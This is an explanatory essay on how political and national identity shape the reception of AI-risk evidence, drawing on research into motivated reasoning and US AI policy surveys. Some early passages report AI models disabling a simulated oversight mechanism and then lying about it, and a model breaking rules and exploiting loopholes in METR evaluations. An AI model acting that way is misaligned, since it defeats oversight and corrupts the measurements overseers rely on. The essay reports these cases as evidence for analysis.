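# How politics and national rivalry shape the reception of evidence about AI risk

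## What it means for evidence to be politically coded

A factual finding is politically coded when accepting or rejecting it comes to signal membership of a party, movement or national camp. Research on AI risk studies the harms that artificial intelligence systems may cause, including fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, lost jobs and, at the extreme, loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups publish findings on these harms, which legislators, regulators and voters have to evaluate. When those findings become politically coded, people's beliefs about how an AI system behaved depend partly on which side they are on.

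Decisions about AI often have to be made before the evidence has settled, which gives group loyalty more influence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

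### Who produces the evidence, and what kinds there are

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions, whereas older systems did one job. Developing a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outside scientist who doubts a company's claim cannot build a copy to check it.

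The companies that make these models, known as developers, commonly publish a safety report when they release one. The report, usually called a "system card" or "model card", describes how the company trained the model, what tests it ran before release and what limits it found. The developer chooses most of what the report includes. It also knows things that outsiders do not, such as what data it used for training and which safety problems came up during development.

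A government AI institute is a public body that tests models and studies their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its work includes measuring how well two models could carry out the steps a program would need to copy itself to new computers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology does some of this work. Independent evaluators also test models, and METR, an American non-profit, is among the best known.

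These bodies produce roughly four kinds of evidence. One kind is the laboratory evaluation, which puts a model in a constructed situation and records what it does. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs"; some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. A worried reader takes this as an early sign of a dangerous ability, while a sceptic answers that the software followed an emphatic instruction in a simulated workplace. Both are reading the same transcript, which alone does not show how the model would behave in a real company. Test results are also harder to interpret because models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and because a test that finds nothing may only have been a weak test.

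Incident reports document cases in which developing or using an AI system caused harm. They reflect real-world conditions more closely than laboratory tests do, but they usually don't show how often harm occurs relative to how much the systems are used. Bengio and colleagues note that many cases of AI-assisted scams and blackmail are on record, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Readers can therefore disagree about whether the reported cases are signs of a much larger problem or only anecdotes.

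Expert judgement fills some of the gaps in the evidence, but experts disagree so widely on the gravest questions that anyone can find a qualified person who agrees with them. Some experts regard human extinction through loss of control as plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Forecasts extend a trend or collect probabilities from people who study the field. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically, and nobody can check a forecast for that year until it arrives.

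Claims about cyberattacks and AI-generated media now have solid empirical support, while claims about what future systems may do rest on modelling, controlled experiments and theory. The further a claim is from direct observation, the more the reader has to assume, for example that a test resembles deployment or that a trend will continue. People can disagree about these assumptions in good faith, but they can also choose the ones that suit their side without noticing.

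### Four different things to disagree about

An argument over an AI finding usually mixes several disputes, which are easier to separate in a real example. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR's main measure is the "time horizon". As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculated the length of task the model completes half the time. But the model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. Counting those runs as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as robust.

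People can dispute *what the system did*, including whether it broke the rules in a given run and how often. Checking the logs can settle most of that. It is harder to establish *how large a risk this implies*. A model that gets round the rules of a test may be more dangerous than its score suggests, or it may just be hard to measure, and choosing between 11 hours and 270 partly means choosing between those interpretations. *What should be done* also depends on costs, liberties and the expected effects of a law, so two people who agree on the size of the risk may still disagree about the response. People can also disagree about *whom to trust*. METR based its overall view partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and a reader who cannot inspect those scores has to decide how much to rely on both organisations.

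Trust can itself become the main object of a political fight. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes trust in science as a new dividing line in the United States, shaped by Americans' political identities and increasingly shaping them in return.

Specialists seem to disagree mostly about the size of the risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into the premises behind them. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their arguments became incompatible. On existential risk, 40.1% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and 25.7% concerned forecasts. Facts about the present accounted for 19.0%, although they made up 38.6% of the premises. Value judgements accounted for 11.1%. The computer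 scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who stand at opposite ends of this debate, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people would have a chance to recover from a serious failure.

The study covers podcast guests, many of them researchers, and the reasons they gave aloud, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. It tells us little about voters. Still, it suggests that as of early 2026, research could narrow much of the dispute among experts. Koçak and colleagues see a danger that disagreements about causes and forecasts will harden into conflicts of identity, which is close to what political coding means.

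### Coding, and what it is easily confused with

Political coding occurs when group membership distorts people's judgements of what a system did and how large a risk that implies. Disagreement over policy is different, and it is normal for supporters of different parties to want different laws, since parties exist to represent different preferences. Coding is partisan when the groups are parties within one country. It is geopolitical when the groups are national camps and people judge a finding by which country it helps or harms. For example, a laboratory might show that a Chinese model reveals dangerous chemistry information under light pressure. If readers in Washington found the method convincing until someone got the same result with an American model, their view of the method would depend on which country the model came from.

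Political coding can affect how people read evidence without their noticing. In what psychologists call identity-protective cognition, people interpret evidence in the way that keeps them in good standing with a group they value. People can also reject evidence openly. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, a theoretical review, distinguishes people who implicitly disregard facts that clash with their political identity from people who adhere to an ideology that explicitly contests science. Such an ideology may target a single claim, a research field, science in general or the whole political elite. People who hold it may know exactly what they are rejecting and why.

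Several related terms describe patterns that can appear without any distortion of evidence. Suppose 100 voters, 50 in each of two parties, rate the danger of frontier models from 0 to 10. If they all start near 5, and then half move to 1 and half to 9, that is polarization, whether or not the split follows party lines. Suppose instead that 50 voters rate the danger at 3 and 50 at 7, with both views equally common in each party. If voters then switch parties until one party holds all the 3s and the other all the 7s, that is sorting, because opinions now line up with party even though nobody's rating has changed.

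American political scientists have argued for years over how much sorting and how much polarization has taken place in their country. Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort*, holds that since the 1970s most voters have sorted themselves into the party that fits their ideology without becoming more extreme. Fiorina insists on the distinction because with sorting "the middle still exists", although neither party welcomes it. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) argues that some partisans have polarized, across whole areas of policy at a time, and that Republicans did so early and thoroughly. Mason (2015) argues that sorting by itself has increased partisan bias, activism and anger, while positions on issues have moved much less.

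A gap between the parties in a survey on AI risk could come from sorting or from people having read different things, so it does not establish political coding. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets by political leaning and found that discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of the AI-risk articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Both shares were higher than those for outlets nearer the centre. Readers who see such different coverage may well come to fear different harms, even if they all reason soundly from what they have read.

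An issue is politicized when it becomes a subject of party conflict. Bolsen and Druckman (2015) use the word more narrowly, to mean stressing the uncertainty inherent in science in order to cast doubt on a scientific consensus, in pursuit of an agenda. That definition suits climate change better than loss of control, on which experts have no consensus, so the broader sense is more useful for AI. An issue can be politicized without the evidence about it becoming politically coded. For example, two parties could fight for years over who should pay for safety testing while both accept the test results.

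Ordinary disagreement about values is different again. One debate that Koçak and colleagues examined is about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company. Eugenia Kuyda, an optimist about them, points to measured reductions in loneliness. Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good people were looking for. No experiment would settle their disagreement, and neither has misread the evidence.

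### Three invented cases

A voter might read that a frontier model found and exploited flaws in banking software during a test, believe it, and think the danger serious. She might still oppose a bill to license such models because she expects licences to shield large companies from small competitors. This is not political coding, because her reading of the test is undistorted. Her opponents may call her a denier, but she accepts the evidence. Whether she is right about what the bill would do is a separate question with its own evidence.

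A man reads an alarming study, learns that its author sells the monitoring software it recommends, and gives the study much less weight. This is source discounting, and up to a point it is correct. How much weight evidence deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an independent laboratory would publish an alarming result 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 9, so a reader who began at even odds should end up 90% confident that the danger is real. If the seller would publish such a result 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, the ratio is 1.5, and the same reader should end up only 60% confident.

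Nobody knows the seller's 60%, so a reader who dislikes the company's politics can put the figure at 85%, arrive at about 51% and regard himself as prudent. From the outside, his discount looks just like an honest one. The same difficulty arises with real, well-regarded sources. METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, but disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published text. A reader may reasonably trust the verdict somewhat less for that reason. An observer could tell a fair discount from a coded one only by knowing whether the reader treats a seller on his own side the same way, which a single judgement about a single study does not reveal.

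A third reader studies a paper on AI deception, checks the method and accepts the result. The next day she hears that senators from the party she opposes have been citing it, and she decides that it was never very convincing. Her reaction is an example of partisan political coding, because she discounts a study when the opposing party cites it but not when her own party does. Parties pick the studies that suit them, so a citation might be a hint that better studies point the other way, but this is equally true of both parties' citations. Experimenters can test for partisan coding directly by giving the same finding to randomly chosen groups of people, attaching one party's name for some groups and the other party's name for the rest, and comparing how many people in each group believe it.

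## How group identity changes the reading of evidence

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed the best-known explanation of why people judge a study by who else believes it. His theory of identity-protective cognition holds that most people lose nothing by being wrong about a distant danger but can lose a good deal by disagreeing with their friends and colleagues about it, and that this difference shapes how they read evidence. The theory has been very influential, but its most striking claim, that the most skilled reasoners are also the most biased, has not held up well.

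### From cultural theory to identity-protective cognition

Kahan built on the work of the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, who in 1970 proposed describing social life along two dimensions. "Group" is how clearly a person stands inside or outside a bounded community, and "grid" is how clearly privileges, claims and obligations define that person's role. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this scheme to disputes over technology and the environment. According to their cultural theory of risk, people tend to perceive dangers in ways that support the form of social organisation they live under and count against rival forms.

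Kahan turned this into a theory about individuals, using questionnaires to place each person on two scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. For example, he asks people whether they agree that government should limit individuals' choices when those choices get in the way of society's good. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and accepting that an environmental danger is serious would justify restricting both. Egalitarian communitarians already blame industry for inequality, so they are more willing to believe that it is also dangerous.

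*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses two examples to show why people have an incentive to agree with their group. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change may find that his colleagues avoid him. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax can expect much the same. Neither person's beliefs can change the climate, so each is personally better off agreeing with the people around them.

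Kahan, Dawson and colleagues conclude in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that people who read climate evidence to fit their group's views are not being irrational, because they are protecting something that matters more to them than an accurate view of the climate. But a country whose citizens all reason this way will be slow to agree on the dangers it faces. Kahan and colleagues also think that very few facts become symbols of group membership. Americans do not disagree along group lines about whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on questions like that people of every outlook generally come to believe what the evidence supports.

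This argument is about ordinary citizens and applies less neatly to the people who make AI policy. A senator's beliefs about a frontier model can affect what happens, so, unlike a refinery worker, a senator has a reason to get the facts right. But a senator may also lose more by disagreeing with the party. Kahan's studies sampled the general public, so they don't show which of these pressures is stronger.

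### Climate change and the scientifically literate

Kahan contrasted his theory with a more familiar one, which he calls the science comprehension thesis. It holds that the public is divided over climate change because many people know too little science or reason too hastily. If so, people who know more science and are better with numbers should worry more about climate change, and their level of concern should depend less on their values.

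Kahan and colleagues tested these predictions on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered basic questions about physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information.

Neither prediction came true. Concern fell very slightly as science literacy rose (a correlation of −0.05) and as numeracy rose (−0.09). Values mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists gave an average rating of 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians gave 7.4. When the researchers combined science literacy and numeracy into one score, egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were slightly more worried than others in their group (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly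 less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people best equipped to follow the science. Kahan and colleagues found that the gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

The survey is strong evidence that people's values are correlated with their beliefs about risk. Its evidence that skill widens the gap is much weaker. The combined score's correlation with concern was 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, so it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the first and about 1.4% in the second. A survey taken at one moment also can't show why the gap widens. Well-informed people might be using their knowledge to defend their group's position, or they might have read more of what their preferred sources publish. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

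They also found that values were not the same as party. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and was only slightly conservative. Yet the two cultural groups differed more in perceived risk than party and ideology would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. A poll on AI that records only party could therefore miss part of a division over values.

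### The same numbers as a skin cream and a gun ban

For their best-known experiment, in the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues recruited 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov, scored their numeracy from 0 to 9 and gave each one a table of invented results to interpret. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a new skin-rash cream. Others read that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The researchers used the same four numbers in every table and changed only the labels, so that the cream or the ban had helped in one version and done harm in the other.

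*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table, to which the last column here adds the percentages:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The figures in the table favour gun control, because crime rose in a smaller share of the 298 cities with it than of the 128 cities without it. People who read the table quickly tend to start from the largest number, the 223 cities with gun control where crime rose. That is far more than the 75 cities with gun control where crime fell, and more than the 107 cities without it where crime rose, so gun control appears to have failed. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both of these common shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer.

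Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the table was about skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. Among those at or above the 90th percentile for numeracy, 75% answered correctly when the table was about skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about guns.

Politics strongly affected the answers about guns. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that among people with a numeracy score of 7, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the data undercut. Among people with a score of 3, the estimated gap was 25 points. The researchers called this "motivated numeracy", meaning that people use their skill with numbers selectively, when it helps their side.

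Kahan and colleagues think the difference comes from when people stop checking. The shortcut always gives the wrong answer. People accept that answer if it suits their politics, however good they are at arithmetic. If it doesn't, numerate people go back, do the calculation properly and find the correct result, which less numerate people usually can't do. The estimates for conservative Republicans fit this explanation well. When the data showed the ban raising crime, numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to identify the correct result, but when the data showed the ban reducing crime, the advantage was only 3 points. For liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when the correct result was welcome and 11 when it was unwelcome.

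These estimates are not precise. The central finding is the 20-point difference between the gap of 45 points and the gap of 25, and its margin of error is 16 points either way, so the true difference might have been as small as 4. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that people did about 26 points better, whatever their politics, when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides already expected gun bans not to work. If that is right, people's expectations affected how they read the table, apart from any wish to stand by their group.

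### Reasonable readers who trust different sources

Expectations may also lead people to read evidence differently when they are not trying to protect their group identity. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), Druckman and McGrath review research on climate opinion and argue that the evidence is "equally consistent" with people who want accurate beliefs but differ over what counts as credible evidence.

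Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how this could happen. It multiplies the odds that a person gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose two readers both think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain AI risk is real. An organisation then publishes an alarming report about it. One reader trusts the organisation. She thinks it would have an 80% chance of publishing an alarming report if the risk were real and a 20% chance if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying her odds by 4 makes them even, so she now puts the chance that the risk is real at 50%.

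The other reader is wary and thinks the organisation would have been likely to sound the alarm either way, with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.7 if it were not. His likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so he moves from 20% to 22%. The two readers started with the same estimate, read the same report and made no mistakes, but their estimates are now 28 points apart.

If the organisation had published a reassuring report instead, the wary reader would have lowered his estimate of the risk from 20% to 14%. He gave such a report a probability of 0.2 if the risk were real and 0.3 if it were not, a likelihood ratio of two-thirds. His estimate rises by about 2 points when the organisation says the danger is real and falls by about 6 when it says it is not, though to anyone watching he looks as if he has made up his mind.

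But someone with his opinion of the organisation should react this way. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever anyone makes toast, people learn little when it sounds and more when it stays silent. His figures also pass a consistency test. He expects the organisation to publish an alarming report 72% of the time and a reassuring one 28% of the time. His estimate rises a little after an alarming report and falls a lot after a reassuring one, and the weighted average of the two resulting estimates is exactly 20%, where he started. A reader who lowered his estimate after reassuring reports but never raised it after alarming ones would fail this test, because he could predict that his estimate would drift down.

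As with the software seller's study, the discount is only as fair as the estimate behind it, here 0.7. If the wary reader chose that number because he dislikes the organisation's politics, he still has the bias that Kahan describes, but it now affects his opinion of the publisher instead of his reading of the report.

Evidence still has some value to a reader with this kind of distrust. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, have a combined ratio of about 3.8, which would move the wary reader nearly as far as one report moved the trusting reader. But ten reports from one organisation are not independent if the same habits produced all of them.

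Differences in trust could also explain why the gap over climate change was widest among the scientifically literate. People who read more take in more from the sources they trust, so if the two sides trust different sources, their best-read members may end up furthest apart. Kahan would accept some of this, since he and his colleagues regard relying on people who share one's outlook as a normal and usually reliable way to learn. They reason that nobody can check everything personally and that it is easier to judge the knowledge of people one understands. In their view, this stops working once a position on a fact becomes a sign of which group someone belongs to. Druckman and McGrath argue that a researcher can't tell whether this has happened just from seeing that two groups disagree.

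### How an experiment could separate identity from trust

Swapping the party name attached to a finding does not fully settle whether group identity biases how people read it, because they may sincerely think the other party's politicians pick weaker studies. The experiment is stronger evidence when the name has no bearing on the finding's reliability, for example when a politician has merely mentioned a study that participants already have in front of them.

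A better design keeps the source the same and reverses the result, as Kahan's group did with the handgun table. The researchers in the story were anonymous, and participants were asked what the numbers showed, not whether gun bans work in real life. This removes most of the influence of trust, but people still have expectations, and someone who sees a surprising result has good reason to check the arithmetic again. To separate the effect of expectations from that of politics, an experimenter has to ask people what they expect before they see the table, then compare people who had the same expectations but different politics.

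Experimenters could also measure the probabilities in the Bayesian calculation directly. Before showing participants a report, they would ask how likely the organisation would be to publish an alarming report if the risk were real, and how likely if it were not. They could then calculate how strongly each person should believe in the risk after reading the report, and compare that with how strongly the person does believe in it. People might also think less of the organisation after an unwelcome report. Some of this drop is consistent with Bayes' rule, because an improbable claim is a reason to doubt whoever makes it, so only a larger drop than the rule allows would count as bias.

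The most direct test of Kahan's theory would be to vary how much people risk socially by disagreeing with their group. Everyone would see the same report from the same source, but half of the participants would expect people from their own party to see their answers. The gap between the parties' answers should widen if people are protecting their standing in the group, and stay the same if they are only following sources they trust. However, participants may say things in public that they don't believe. Paying them for correct answers would help show how much of the gap comes from this, although payment may also make them try harder.

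### What survives of motivated numeracy

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the handgun result. One early failure came from Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, disputes whether their study was a proper replication. The original researchers also objected that some failed attempts used small samples of people who were easy to recruit and might not represent typical Americans.

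Persson, Andersson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), repeated the test after registering their plan in advance, which guards against choosing the analysis that gives the nicest result. Their findings did not clearly confirm the theory, and later writers disagree about how to classify them. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, which questions the proposed explanation for the effect, lists the study among those that did not find it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count the study as mixed.

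To meet the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. In January 2022 they gave 2,355 people tables containing Kahan's numbers. Each table was about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

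Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so they did read the data in their own side's favour. But numerate people were no more prone to this. They did better than less numerate people by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the result was welcome. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what participants already believed about each topic, political identity still made a difference of 8.1 points, and prior belief made a separate difference of about 6.

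On gun control, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's. People in the lower half for numeracy were about 19 points more accurate when the result suited them, compared with only about 2 points for people in the upper half. This finding warrants some caution because it rests on roughly 470 people, compared with about 550 in the original. The study was twice the size of Kahan's overall, but it split its participants among five topics. The combined evidence from all five is much stronger, and it shows no sign that greater numeracy makes the bias worse.

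Most other tests of motivated numeracy have also failed to support it. Stagnaro and colleagues cite one independent success, in an Australian sample, along with six failures and three mixed results, though this count ignores the size and quality of the studies. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some politicians promoted as a treatment. Republicans and Democrats did about equally well on all of them, even though the parties had fought bitterly over these subjects.

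Research on what people believe, rather than how they read a table, has produced similar findings. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2022), McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook looked at a range of scientific controversies that supposedly divide people by ideology and found very little partisan disagreement on most of them. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the science, and basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of beliefs. McPhetres and colleagues want educators to concentrate on science literacy and critical thinking. Kahan regards both as valuable but doubts that they can end a dispute that has become a matter of identity.

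The bias also seems to affect both liberals and conservatives. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals, and Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later set out to replicate it. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, numeracy did not increase the bias in either liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans.

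The evidence therefore still supports the simpler part of Kahan's theory, that Americans misread figures in their own side's favour. In the best study the effect was 8 or 9 points. Expectations that the researchers measured imperfectly might explain some of that, but probably not all of it. The evidence no longer supports the claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased. Across the five topics, the most numerate people favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did. A legislator who hires technically trained staff can expect fewer mistakes in reading a safety evaluation, but the remaining mistakes may still favour one political side.

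### From guns and climate to AI

Most of this research concerns climate change and guns, with some work on nuclear power, Covid-19 and a few other disputes. None of the experiments described above tested how people interpret findings about AI, so applying the results to AI risk means extrapolating from other subjects.

The effect may be weaker for AI, at least at first. According to the theory, people bend evidence to protect their identity only when they know which belief their group expects of them. Most Americans know their party's position on guns, but many would struggle to name its position on a model that disables its own monitoring in a test. The Covid-19 results also suggest that even a fierce political fight does not always change how people read a table of figures.

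Kahan's two scales don't give a clear prediction for AI. Hierarchical individualists might dismiss the risks because accepting them would mean restricting a major industry. But they also value established authority, so machines that escape human direction might alarm them. Egalitarian communitarians might worry about powerful companies and still suspect that talk of catastrophe distracts from discrimination and lost jobs. Both groups' reactions might also vary from one AI risk to another, in which case a single question about how dangerous AI is would hide the pattern.

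Researchers could easily adapt the handgun table to find out. One row could show companies that must submit their models to outside testing and the other companies that need not, with columns for whether serious incidents rose or fell. The researchers would first ask people what they expected and how much they trusted the source, and would include the skin-cream table as a comparison. Repeating the test every year would make it most useful. If Republicans and Democrats read the table alike at first and began to differ only after their leaders took opposite positions on testing, while reading the skin-cream table as they always had, that would be good evidence that the subject was becoming politically coded.

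## How AI risk is acquiring a party in the United States

Kahan thinks that whether a factual question becomes a sign of group membership depends more on how it enters politics than on what it is about. AI offers a partial check on this idea, because researchers surveyed American politicians before their parties had settled positions on AI and found that Republicans and Democrats agreed on much. By November 2026, many Democratic candidates were campaigning against the AI industry, while President Trump's administration opposed most regulation of it. But both parties remain internally split, and so far they differ more over policy than over what AI systems do.

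### Two vaccines

Kahan's main example compares the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. In 1991 federal health officials recommended vaccinating every infant against hepatitis B. State health agencies then added the vaccine to those that schools require, mostly without a public fight, and parents usually heard about it from their child's doctor. By 2006, when the first HPV vaccine arrived, more than 90% of American children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine.

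Merck, the maker of that HPV vaccine, first sought approval for girls and young women only, and it lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine for schoolgirls, which left the decision to elected politicians. Many parents first learned of the vaccine from news stories about religious conservatives fighting women's health groups. Kahan argues that if health agencies had handled the vaccine as usual, most parents would have seen it as just another vaccination.

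Two cases can't prove this. Children get the hepatitis B vaccine as babies and the HPV vaccine at around 11 or 12, when parents are more likely to connect it with sex, so some parents would have objected to the HPV vaccine anyway. But the comparison shows that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease doesn't have to divide Americans by party.

### Four partisan triggers

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines state lawmaking on AI between 2019 and 2022 and proposes four "partisan triggers", features of a policy debate that activate existing party divisions on a new issue.

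The first trigger is how people define the problem. Neither party has a ready answer to the complaint that nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions, but legislators already know which side they are on if the complaint is that it discriminates by race. The second is the policy tool. A duty to tell job applicants about an algorithm alarms few Republicans, while a regulator with new powers revives the old argument about the size of government. The third is which stakeholders take part. Disputes between business lobbies and civil rights groups follow familiar party lines, whereas academics can be acceptable to both sides.

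The last trigger is an issue's policy area. Policing, insurance and education each have their own committees, lobbies and long-running disputes, and AI could fall under any of them. A bill's sponsors can therefore look for the area with the fewest hostile legislators, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey. Only 129 offices took part, about 2%, though these came from 44 states. Some of the answers divided sharply by party and others hardly at all:

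| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Risks of autonomous vehicles outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

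Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to. On social and ethical questions, both parties ranked academics second on average.

The sample is too small to measure small differences between the parties reliably. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so any percentage for them has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also differ from those who don't. A 6-point gap could be due to chance, or the true gap could be larger. The gaps of 29 to 36 points are too large to explain by chance, and they concern government power, the police and the military, on which the parties already disagreed.

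### How Idaho reached a unanimous vote

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law regulating pretrial risk assessment algorithms. These programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial, and supporters of bail reform wanted them to replace cash bail. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored HB 118, which would have required proof that such programs were free of bias.

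That definition of the problem met opposition in committee. Supporters said the algorithms could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that the programs did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, also opposed the bill. He argued that cash bail was already unfair to people without money, while bias in the algorithms was only theoretical.

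Chaney then changed the argument, saying the main trouble was that nobody could tell how much weight a program gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly passed committee, its sponsors also softened it by dropping the requirement to prove an absence of bias. The remaining bill gave the public a right to inspect the documents behind each program, with no exception for trade secrets.

A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it shifted the bill's subject from crime to government software in general.

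The most active stakeholder was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The coalition's director, Jeff Clayton, helped draft the bill and testified for it. A Republican legislature therefore heard the case for regulation from an established industry, and the bill passed unanimously.

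The legislators never agreed on whether the algorithms were biased, but they unanimously passed a law that did not require them to agree. The inspections it allows might later provide evidence about this. Passing a law this way is useful for anyone who wants legislation, but a unanimous vote on such a law is little evidence of whether the two parties accept the same facts.

In 2021, a Colorado bill on algorithms in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics testified for a bill to limit the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses spoke against it. Republicans split over that bill, even though it was stricter in some ways than the insurance bill.

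Several triggers changed at once in each of these cases, so nobody can say how much the academics mattered in Colorado compared with the subject of the bill. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of party conflict. They suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted weak rules to avoid stronger ones, while Democrats may have accepted them as a first step.

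### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after that period of state lawmaking. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, town and city officials before and after the release, with 524 respondents in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

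So the attention that followed ChatGPT did not at first push the parties apart. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad; a year later the figures were 22% and 55%.

Party affiliation affected what officials wanted done more than what they expected to happen. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about most risks and benefits, but Democrats supported almost every policy more strongly, from safety rules for AI systems to higher corporate taxes. This is ordinary disagreement over policy. It is also easy to agree that government should regulate AI when the question doesn't specify who would do it or how.

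Hatz and colleagues nevertheless see a danger in the policy gap, because research suggests that on polarized issues voters tend to follow their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. A leader's signal about which position their side takes, known as an elite cue, could therefore turn a disagreement about laws into one about facts. A voter who learns only that her party opposes testing rules may conclude that the dangers those rules address are exaggerated.

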